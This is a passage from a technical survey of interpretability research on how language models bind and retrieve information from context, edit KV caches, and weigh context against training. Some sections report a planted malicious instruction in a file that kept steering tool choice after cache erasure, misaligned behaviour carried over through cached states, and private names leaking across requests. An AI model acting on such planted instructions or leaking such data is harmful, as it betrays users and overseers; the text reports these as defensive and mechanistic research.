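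Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed that induction heads form such a circuit. Every word that came right after "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so repeating any of those words is always a valid step. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero hurt performance far more than removing random heads.

| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Approximate accuracy |
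|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid remained visible in the plot without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads. Arditi explains this by the way previous-token heads mix each word with its predecessor, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "apple" then contains "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours. To test the idea without a language model, Arditi gave each grid position *i* a random vector *e<sub>i</sub>* and added the average of its neighbours *N*(*i*):

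$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

This step alone was enough to produce the grid in the plot. Under this explanation, the grid is a side effect of how the model does the task. The explanation is incomplete because previous-token heads are active from the first words of the walk, while the grid becomes clear only much later.

Other interventions suggest that the grid directions do affect the answer. Park and colleagues shifted the last word's activation along three of these directions to another word's position on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word in 68% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a reply to both sides, jackransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace had no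 noticeable effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. jackransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how these heads contribute.

These results do not show that the model uses the grid as a map. The same directions also help distinguish the 16 words from one another, so changing them could cause an induction head to match the wrong word.

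A model with a usable map should be able to answer questions that cannot be answered by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters a walk, followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule such as "two steps down". The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. Their accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid and usually lower on other layouts, although their activations during the walk reflected the layout. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues use the term "inert" for information that can be read from a model's activations but that the model does not use. The models even struggled to name a valid next step when a few formatting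 tokens separated the walk from the answer. An induction head would have the same difficulty, since the current token would no longer be a word from the grid.

The rest of the prompt can change how much the model uses the layout. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and arrangement of words. This improved performance in nine models from seven families. In the Qwen3 models they examined most closely, a probe recovered the layout equally well with and without the examples. But removing the directions used by the probe generally hurt the right answer more when the examples were present, even after subtracting the harm from removing random directions. Matsutani and colleagues describe the models' use of the layout as partial and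 attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely candidates.

### Binding IDs and the swap experiment

Linking "key" to the red box and "coin" to the blue one is an example of binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding mainly in LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. In the main task, a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

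One proposal is that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding ID. If a prompt says that the red box contains a key and the blue box contains a coin, "red" and "key" would share one label, and "blue" and "coin" would share another. To answer a question about the red box, the model would retrieve the object whose label matches that of "red".

The activation at "France" might instead contain "Alice" directly. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in a text about two other people. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital, although the new activations came from a text that never mentioned her. This result is expected if the model uses shared labels, since both countries belonged to the first pair in their texts.

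The swap experiment changed the labels themselves. It assumes that the model simply adds a label to the vector for each word:

$$\Gamma(a,k)=f(a)+b(k)$$

Here *f*(*a*) represents the country *a* and *b*(*k*) is the label of pair *k*. The average activation at the second country minus the average at the first, over 500 samples, is approximately the difference between their labels. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the labels and leave the countries unchanged. The same procedure works for the names. The table gives the model's accuracy as judged by the original text.

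| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model link each person to the other's country, and swapping both sets restored the original links. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Labels from other tasks also worked. With three pairs in the text, label differences taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71 accuracy, compared with 0.88 for the original task's labels and 0.33 for guessing.

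Feng and Steinhardt held the activations at all other positions fixed, so the experiment shows how the model reads the labels but not how it creates them. They also found a question-answering task in which the model bound one item directly to the other, without a shared label.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model makes and uses such labels. In one of their short stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. If the characters cannot see each other's actions, the right answer is "coffee" for Carla's belief about the cup and "unknown" for her belief about the bottle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of these questions correctly, and the analysis covers only the stories it got right.

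According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds Carla's drink in four steps:

1. **Source information.** The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. **Address copy.** Attention copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they form an address. The same position holds the drink's own label.
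3. **Pointer copy.** When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the final token as a pointer.
4. **Retrieval.** The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key vector. They match because they are copies of the same information, so an attention head brings the content stored beside the address to the final token.

This lookback retrieves only the drink's label, "second". The model then uses this label as the pointer for another lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee". An induction circuit copies information about a word only to the next position, whereas a lookback copies the same information both to where the content is stored and to where the model will need it.

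The evidence comes from activation patching, also known as interchange interventions, between related stories. To test the address, Prakash and colleagues used a story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those from the same words in the reversed story, which kept the words the same but changed their labels. The model then tended to answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup, most strongly when they patched layers 33 to 38 of 80.

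Prakash and colleagues used another patch to distinguish the pointer from the content. They copied the final token's activation from the related story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, into the original one. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the activation carried the label "first". When they patched after layer 56, the model output "tea", so the activation by then carried the word itself.

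The model used another lookback when the story stated that one character could see the other. Patching the sentence that stated this changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, patching worked only if it covered both the sentence and those tokens, as expected if the address and the pointer have to match. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what content this lookback retrieves.

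### Position, name or the answer itself

With only two drinks, the label "second" is enough to identify one of them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists, with up to 20 pairs or triples of items, and distinguished three mechanisms that could retrieve the answer at the final token. A positional mechanism uses the order of the groups, such as "the first box". A lexical mechanism uses the item in the question, such as "the red box". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, such as "key", which the model follows to that word in the context.

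Position here means order of mention, not token number. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that swapping the token positions of two names after the model had labelled them hardly affected its answers.

The three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that separate them. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is about Tim. In the counterfactual prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the final token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the layers that retrieve the answer.

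| What guides the model after the patch | Answer |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Lexical: Ann's pair | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing from the patch | tea |

In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, position determined the answer almost entirely at the beginning and end of the list, but in only about 20% of cases in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the patched position, which suggests that the model represented order only roughly there. Lexical and reflexive information mattered more in the middle. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

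Whether the model relies more on the lexical or the reflexive mechanism depends on where the answer appears in its group. If the answer comes last, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", its activation can contain information about Tim, and the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the activation at the answer, "Tim", contains nothing about tea because "tea" comes later, so the model relies on the reflexive mechanism.

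The "pie" result could also mean that the patch carried the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual answers that did not occur in the original prompt, such as "cod". When they patched the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the patch carried a pointer to a word that wasn't in the prompt. The model did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, because by then the activation contained the answer itself.

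They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>* are the groups indicated by position, name and pointer. The first term is a bell curve that can be wider in the middle of the list, while the other two each raise the score of a single group. After fitting the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with Gemma's probabilities on combinations of groups they had held out. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.95. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered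 its score to 0.85.

The comparison used probabilities averaged over 150 patched prompts for each combination, so the formula describes average behaviour and may predict individual answers less well. A close match also does not rule out other explanations.

### Separating the parts of a query-key match

The patches above changed whole activations or parts of the residual stream. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the same kinds of information in the queries and keys of single heads. Their method needs no trained features, unlike the query-key attribution of Kamath and colleagues. It compares cases in which a query and a key vector share a property with cases in which they do not:

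$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\big[qk^{\top}\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb E\big[qk^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\big]$$

The matrix *qk*<sup>⊤</sup> contains the product of every number in the query vector with every number in the key vector. Subtracting the two averages leaves the products that depend on the shared property. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the few directions in the queries and keys that account for most of the difference.

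Lee and colleagues used prompts that assigned nine items to nine lettered boxes and asked which box held a given item. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected nine attention heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they always asked about the same item and compared its box with the others. To isolate identity, they used two versions of the question, each about a different item, and compared the two items' boxes. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten.

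They then swapped the order and identity parts of the key vectors between the right box and another box. Swapping either part alone moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect. The test measured only attention, not the model's answer.

The method can also split the attention score for a single prompt into parts due to order and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. In one example, both parts favoured a wrong box to some extent, an error that could be hard to see in the final attention weights. But researchers have to choose the properties in advance, and if the directions for two properties overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever property they remove first.

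### From lists to natural text

The binding studies all use short, regular statements so that researchers can change one link at a time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the text somewhat more natural by adding sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. Their account held up well at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and positional information had nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that these two changes together may explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

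The filler sentences contained nothing the model needed to track. Ordinary documents use pronouns and several names for the same thing, and they update facts given earlier. If a later sentence moved the key from the red box to the blue one, "key" would have been paired with both boxes. The experiments do not show whether a model would then replace the old label, keep both, or work out the current location only when a question requires it.

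## Stored source text versus conclusions already drawn from it

Suppose that, after prefill, an application changes the first sentence of the box prompt so that the red box holds a ring instead of a key. Replacing the cached states at token 6 may not change the answer, because the model computed the states at the 13 later tokens from a prompt that contained "key".

Ordinary services avoid this problem by recomputing everything that follows an edit. This is slow for a long text, so several groups have tried to change parts of a cache directly. Their experiments also help trace information, because they distinguish what the model takes from the source itself and what it takes from later states.

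### Four operations on a cache

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, divide a processed text *x* into a prefix *p*, the source span *e* and a suffix *s*:

$$x=p\oplus e\oplus s$$

The model computes the states of *p* before it reaches *e*, so they contain nothing about it. The span can affect an answer by two routes. The question and answer tokens can attend to the cached states of *e*, or to the states of *s*, which the model computed with *e* in view. Four operations change these routes:

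1. Masking is attention knockout applied after prefill, so that the question and answer tokens cannot attend to the positions of *e*. The cached states of *e* stay in memory, and those of *s* stay as they were.
2. Editing replaces the keys and values of *e*, for example with those for a new value, and leaves the states of *s* as they were.
3. Rebuilding recomputes the states of *s* with *e* hidden or replaced. The later tokens can keep their positions. If the software deletes the text of *e* and runs prefill again, the later tokens also move forward.
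4. Compacting deletes the cached entries of *e* and closes the gap. Most current models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the software rotates the keys of *s* to match their new positions. It keeps their content.

Only rebuilding removes the influence of *e* on *s*.

### A decision stored after the order status

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* tests cache editing on decisions that a customer-service agent might make. Its only author, Bojie Li, works at Pine AI, and much of the paper argues that cache editing can make such agents faster.

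In the main example, a policy allows the model to cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After prefill, the status changes from "pending" to "shipped", so the model should now refuse to cancel the order. The experiment compares four caches.

| Cache | States of the status field | States after the field |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old |
| Field only | new | old |
| Full downstream | new | new |
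| Oracle (clean prefill) | new | new |

Recovery here runs from 0 for the stale cache to 1 for the oracle. Refreshing only the field gave −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the model still acted on the old status. This suggests that the model hardly uses the field when it makes the decision. Refreshing the field and everything after it gave 1.0, which the design guarantees because the resulting cache is the same as the oracle.

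The published prompt uses a similar decision about a refund. The customer's account role changes from verified administrator to suspended user, and a rule requires the model to pass requests from suspended users to another team. The role takes up two of about 958 tokens and comes before the rule. In one example in the paper, the positions with the largest effect on the decision included the punctuation at the end of the rule and some instruction tokens near the end of the prompt. The end of the rule is the first position where both the role and its consequence are available to the model.

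The later tokens might hold a copy of the role instead of a conclusion. To test this, Bojie Li kept the role the same and changed a single token in the rule. For a customer who is a verified administrator, the correct decision is to pass the request on if the rule blocks verified administrators and to grant it if the rule blocks suspended users. Copying the states of the tokens after the changed one from one run into the other reversed the decision, with recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Copying only the states of the changed token had almost no effect (−0.007 to 0.007).

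A copy of the role can't explain this, since the role was the same in both runs. But the later states could still hold a copy of the changed rule, with the comparison made only at the last token. Another experiment makes this less likely. It used every combination of role and rule, so averaging the activations for each decision should cancel out the role and the rule and leave only the conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching along the direction between the two averages recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B (0.10) and Mistral-7B (0.07) and close to zero in Qwen3-8B, so the causal evidence for a stored conclusion is much weaker in some models.

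In the three main models, a few tokens carried most of the effect. Copying the states at the eight later positions with the largest individual effects recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which the paper tested on a slightly different task, the selected positions recovered about 0.95, but random ones recovered 0.48 and 0.53. The information was apparently spread much more widely in those two models.

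In the paper's false-note test, the role and everything before it supported one decision, while the later states came from a run that supported the other. In the three main models, the decision followed the later states, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. The cache in this test is a mixture much like the field-only cache, so the test mostly confirms the first result. It also shows that replacing the states at eight positions was enough to reverse the decision in most cases.

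### Cases where the field still matters

According to the paper's abstract, the field's own keys and values drive less than 1% of the decision across four model families. In Mistral-7B, however, refreshing the field alone recovered 13.7% of the decision in a test with 18 examples.

The field matters more when the answer requires little inference. When the question asked for an attribute the field stated almost word for word, refreshing the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63. Refreshing the field also recovered 0.55 in Llama-3.1-70B when the field was in a block of user notes that the software had cached separately and then inserted into the context.

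The largest exception is chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Refreshing the field alone always led Qwen3-8B to the right decision when it reasoned first, and never did when it answered directly. The reasoning tokens can attend to the field again, which lets the model work out a new conclusion. In one run, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning from the edited cache, compared with 249 after a clean prefill. Many current models reason by default, so the main result applies mostly to models that answer directly.

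Later text can also override a stored conclusion. Qwen3-8B made the right decision on all eight tasks tested when the prompt included a later line giving the new value and stating that it replaced the old one. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and reevaluate the case was less effective than simply stating the new value.

### Answers that follow a deleted sentence

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, removed the source from the cache. In their text, one sentence says that register S is online, and a later one says only that register M mirrors S. After prefill, they kept the cached states of the later sentence and an unrelated decoy, and asked for M's status. They then repeated the test with cached states computed from a text in which S was offline. The remaining words and their positions were the same in both versions, so only the deleted sentence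 could make the answers differ.

In the 99 pairs where Qwen3-8B answered the two versions differently, the answers always followed the deleted value. This count excludes pairs in which the deleted sentence made no difference. In a larger replication, the deleted sentence made a difference in 131 of 256 pairs, never in the opposite direction.

The model could recover only small amounts of information in this way. With two possible states, it picked the right one 93% of the time, but with four or eight it did about as well as guessing. It never recovered a three-digit number in 192 attempts. Yet probes on the remaining cached values identified the right one of four or eight states almost perfectly. At least for these states, then, the information was still in the cache, but the model could not use it.

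The wording of the later sentence also affected recovery. Qwen3-8B recovered the deleted check result 94% of the time when the sentence read that an alert flag "was made consistent with" the result, but 52% of the time, close to chance, when it read that the flag "was written from" the result. Probes recovered the result at least 99% of the time with every wording, so a model can fail to report deleted information that its cached states still contain.

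Cai and Cai did not find the effect in real conversations. Later turns that touched on a topic without stating the answer carried no detectable trace of it. They also studied 247 runs of an agent that used tools to answer questions. When they removed the tool output in which the answer first appeared, the model still favoured the right answer in 242 runs. In 232 of these, the answer still appeared as text elsewhere in the history, often because the agent had written it down. In practice, most of what remains after a deletion may be ordinary text. An unchanged answer does not show that the model never needed the deleted passage.

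Training can make a model rely much more on such states. The models in *MEMENTO* (2026) learn to reason in blocks and summarise each block. The software then masks the block but keeps the summary's cached states, which the model computed while it could still attend to the whole block. When the software recomputed these states from only the prompt and earlier summaries, with the wording unchanged, a Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The original states evidently contained useful information that the summaries' words did not. These models were trained to work this way, so the size of the drop may differ in other models.

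### A stronger preference, a worse answer

Deleting or hiding an outdated record can also remove information that the model still needs. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one record lists a duration of 12 hours and a later record changes it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. The correct answer is now 18 hours, but masking the first record hides the unit along with the old number.

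Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on 60 such updates and measured how strongly each preferred the new answer to the old one:

$$m=\log p(\text{new answer})-\log p(\text{old answer})$$

Masking the old record raised this margin by 7 to 23 in all eight models, compared with masking an equally long irrelevant passage. Yet six models gave fewer complete answers with the old record masked than with nothing masked. A complete answer had to have the right number, unit and format, and the model had to stop after giving it. The Qwen3 models often left out the unit or wrote just "units", and Llama-3.2-3B sometimes gave the wrong one. Two Gemma models usually gave the right quantity but kept writing until they reached the length limit.

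The margin can rise even if the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose masking lowers the log-probability of "18 hours" from −1 to −4 and that of "12 hours" from −3 to −16. The margin rises from 2 to 12. In seven of the eight models, the new answer became less likely on average, but the old answer's log-probability fell even more. Many patching studies use a similar difference between two scores, so they can miss the same kind of damage.

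When Zhou and colleagues masked only the old number and left the unit visible, all eight models answered all 60 questions completely. The losses had come from hiding the whole record when only part of it was out of date.

### Who employed the creator of Abe Sapien?

Zhou and colleagues also studied questions that require several facts. In one history, Mike Mignola created the comic-book character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update makes Stanton the creator of Abe Sapien, which changes the employer of the character's creator from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar.

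Masking the old record about the creator hides the only visible link between Abe Sapien and Mignola, though the text still says that Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics. The model may still be able to answer the historical question from the context, because later cached states, computed while the old record was visible, can supply the link. Compacting the cache keeps those states, while rebuilding it replaces them with states computed without the link.

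The experiment used 600 cases of this kind, each with one question about the current facts and one about the earlier facts. The old record was unavailable in every condition in the table.

| Model | Question | Masked | Rebuilt | Compacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | current | 86.3% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | historical | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | current | 66.3% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
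| Llama-3.2-3B | historical | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | current | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | historical | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Rebuilding the later states at their original positions lowered historical accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points. Compacting the cache, which moved the later tokens but kept the content of their states, changed historical accuracy by about one point at most. The information about the old record was therefore in the content of the later states. This information also seems to have interfered with answering questions about the present, since both Qwen models answered them better after rebuilding. Llama's improvement was too small to be certain.

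Models may know from training who created Abe Sapien, which could explain some of the right answers that remained after rebuilding. But on questions that a model got wrong without any history, masking still kept its advantage over deleting the records and running prefill again, so training does not explain the whole difference. The experiment does not show whether the later states hold a copy of the link to Mignola or already hold the conclusion that Abe Sapien's creator works for Dark Horse Comics.

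### Erased instructions and leaked names

Li and colleagues define erasing by comparison with a text that never contained the span. If *u* is a later request and *a* is a likely response to it, an edited cache succeeds if

$$P\big(a\mid \text{edited cache},u\big)\approx P\big(a\mid \text{cache of }p\oplus s,\,u\big)$$

This is a demanding standard, because it covers every likely response to the request.

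In one test, they hid two numbers with the same label in texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, erased the first number, and asked the model for the number with that label. In Llama-3.1-8B, rebuilding all the later states always produced the right answer. Rebuilding only 15% of them produced it 21% to 34% of the time, and compacting the cache produced it at most 3% of the time. Telling the model to ignore the first number worked 5% of the time on the shortest texts and 51% on the longest.

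A model can fail this test even if the erased number did not survive. Compacting often led Qwen3-8B to give the right number along with others that matched neither it nor the erased one. This looks more like general damage to the cache than memory of the deleted text.

A test with malicious instructions gives clearer evidence of residual influence. Li and colleagues inserted a file with an instruction to choose a particular wrong tool, then tried to erase it. After compacting, the file's own cached states were gone, but the model still chose wrongly in 72 of 100 cases. In about 53 of those, it picked the tool that the deleted file had named.

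Li and colleagues train a small add-on to the model that writes new keys and values in place of the erased span, which are meant to counteract what the later states retain. This method matched full rebuilding on the number test in Llama-3.1-8B. On the tool test, the model still chose wrongly in 14 of 100 cases, each time picking the tool from the erased file. Li and colleagues describe the erasure as functional, not exact, because the later states in the cache still reflect the deleted text even when the model behaves as if it had never seen it.

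Such traces can also carry private information from one request to another. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) built a system that caches a document once and reuses its states after different introductions. During development, they gave GPT-OSS-120B a prompt with a person's surname followed by a document that did not contain the name. They kept only the document's cached states and reused them in a new request that asked the model to say the name. For 35 of 100 surnames, the model produced the right one in at least one of three attempts. When no name had come before the document, no names leaked.

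The prompt that created the cache had asked the model to recall the name, which encouraged leaks, so 35% is not an estimate of how often they would happen in normal use. The result does show that a cache can hold more than the choice between two states that Qwen3-8B recovered in Cai and Cai's experiment. Ikeda and colleagues now create document caches in a separate request that contains no user information.

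### The same text processed by different models

Cached states also depend on the model that computed them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters extra training on 12 narrow tasks, such as always answering in German. They then had each original model answer from the cache computed by its retrained version, and vice versa.

When the original model used the retrained model's cache, it usually answered in German too, although the prompt didn't ask for it. The tendency to refuse harmless requests transferred in the same way, and harmful tendencies transferred in part. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the retrained model's cached states for the prompt and the answer so far. Giving the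 retrained model the original model's cache mostly removed these behaviours.

Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer. They seem to depend on the weights the model uses while writing the answer. The division was less clear with a higher learning rate or when training changed all the weights, because the retrained models then relied less on their own caches.

Loos and Eberle also replaced the cache one token at a time and found that a few positions caused most of the change. These positions held tokens in the standard system prompt and the markers that format a conversation, especially the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why the training attached the behaviour to them.

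An influence found in the cache therefore does not necessarily come from the text. The retrained weights held the habit of answering in German, and prefill wrote it into the states of a prompt that contained nothing about it. A researcher who found that these states controlled the answer would still have to change the prompt or the weights to learn where the information came from.

### When a model has forgotten deleted text

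After masking or compacting, the model can no longer attend to the deleted passage, but it may still retain information from it. The instruction to choose a particular tool kept working after its own states were gone, and the surnames leaked from the states of a document whose text did not contain them.

Rebuilding all the later states removes the passage's influence from the cache. An application normally does this when it deletes a message and resends the rest of the conversation. But if the model has already written a reply or a summary based on the passage, that text goes through prefill again and brings some of the information back. The application would have to remove that text too, and any copies in an external store.

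Asking the model about the deleted passage is a weak test of forgetting. The model can fail to report information that a probe still finds, and a question about the current facts may not reveal what a question about the past would. Cai and Cai used a more sensitive test. They prepared two versions of the passage, deleted each one after prefill and checked whether the answers differed. A difference means the deleted text still has an effect, though finding none only rules out an effect on the questions tested.

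## Answers from the context versus answers from training

Suppose an application gives a model the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asks for the capital of Uganda. The model answers "Kampala". It may have taken the word from the document, but many models would give the same answer without the document. Most questions about real documents have this ambiguity, which the box prompt avoided by using invented facts.

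Researchers can remove one source by withholding the document or by asking about events after the model's training ended. They can also supply a document that contradicts what the model learned, then check which source the answer followed. Neither method directly shows what the model did when the document was present and correct. Finding that out requires tracing, which is easier once we know what recall from training looks like inside a model.

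### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps, based on their knockout experiments and further tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers first add many facts about the company to the representation of the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the company's representation.

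The first step was tested by switching off ten neighbouring MLP layers at the subject and applying the logit lens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Switching off early MLP layers reduced the share of the top 50 words that were related to the subject by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

For the last step, they applied the lens to what each attention layer adds at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's top word was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention layers' extraction rate from 68.2% to 30.2%. At the subject, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. This selection also depended on the enrichment. When attention read the subject's activations from an early layer instead, the extraction rate fell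 by up to half.

Attention heads themselves seem to store some of the facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, at least one head's value and output matrices linked the subject directly to the answer. A head that attends to "Uganda" and writes "Kampala" may therefore be supplying knowledge from training, even though its input comes from the prompt.

### Differences between model families

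The contributions of MLP layers and attention to factual recall vary by model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. Restoring early MLP outputs at the subject had a large effect in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

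In a second test, which gave a different result, Choe and colleagues restored the activation at the subject but kept either the attention or the MLP output corrupted in the layer where the effects had been most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the MLP output corrupted removed 84% of the restoration effect, while keeping the attention output corrupted removed only 8%. They suggest that information blocked in one attention layer can take another route. When they set attention outputs to zero across five neighbouring early layers, the subject's activations in the Qwen models lost many of their related words.

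Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than MLP layers do in Qwen. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that both matter in Qwen, which is also how their appendix describes the wider set of Qwen models. The DeepSeek models they tested are Qwen and LLaMA models retrained on DeepSeek's outputs, so they do not add a fourth design, and each largely followed the pattern of its base model. It remains unclear why the patterns differ.

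### When the document contradicts training

In conflict experiments, the context and the training data support different answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) prompted models with, for example, the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They combined 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, for 62,992 prompts in total. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models gave it more often overall.

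Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to find heads that raise the score of one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4B, they called one a memory head because it consistently raised the score of the true capital relative to the false one. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 increased the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88% and reduced the share of memorised answers to 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so this experiment shows that the head can control the answer but not how much it normally affects it. Making models favour the memorised answer was harder, and Yu and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not generalise well.

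Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 cases, although it had completed all of these facts correctly without the false statement. In early layers, the logit lens showed "Apple" most strongly at the "iPhone" positions and "Google" most strongly at the "Google" position. Attention layers later wrote most of the information about both answers to the last position and contributed more than MLP layers to the false answer's lead.

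The heads with the largest effects all attended to the word "Google", including those that favoured "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the score for "Google" rather than raising the one for "Apple". Strong attention to a document can therefore be part of how a model suppresses the document's answer.

Later work shows how much these results depend on the set-up. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Larger models again relied more on training than smaller ones did. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 models but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, perhaps because models trained on far more text learn even rare facts well.

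Replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant biology between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text made some Qwen3 and Ministral models follow the statement less often, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively.

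A model evidently has no fixed preference between the context and its training, and the same may be true of individual attention heads. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, the 2025 study that introduced the dataset they use, ParaConflict, found that heads can switch which source they favour after a slight change in the conflict between the two.

When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test. When given a false statement, they followed it because they had no competing knowledge, so these cases provide no evidence about how a model resolves a conflict between its prompt and its training.

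### In-context heads and parametric heads

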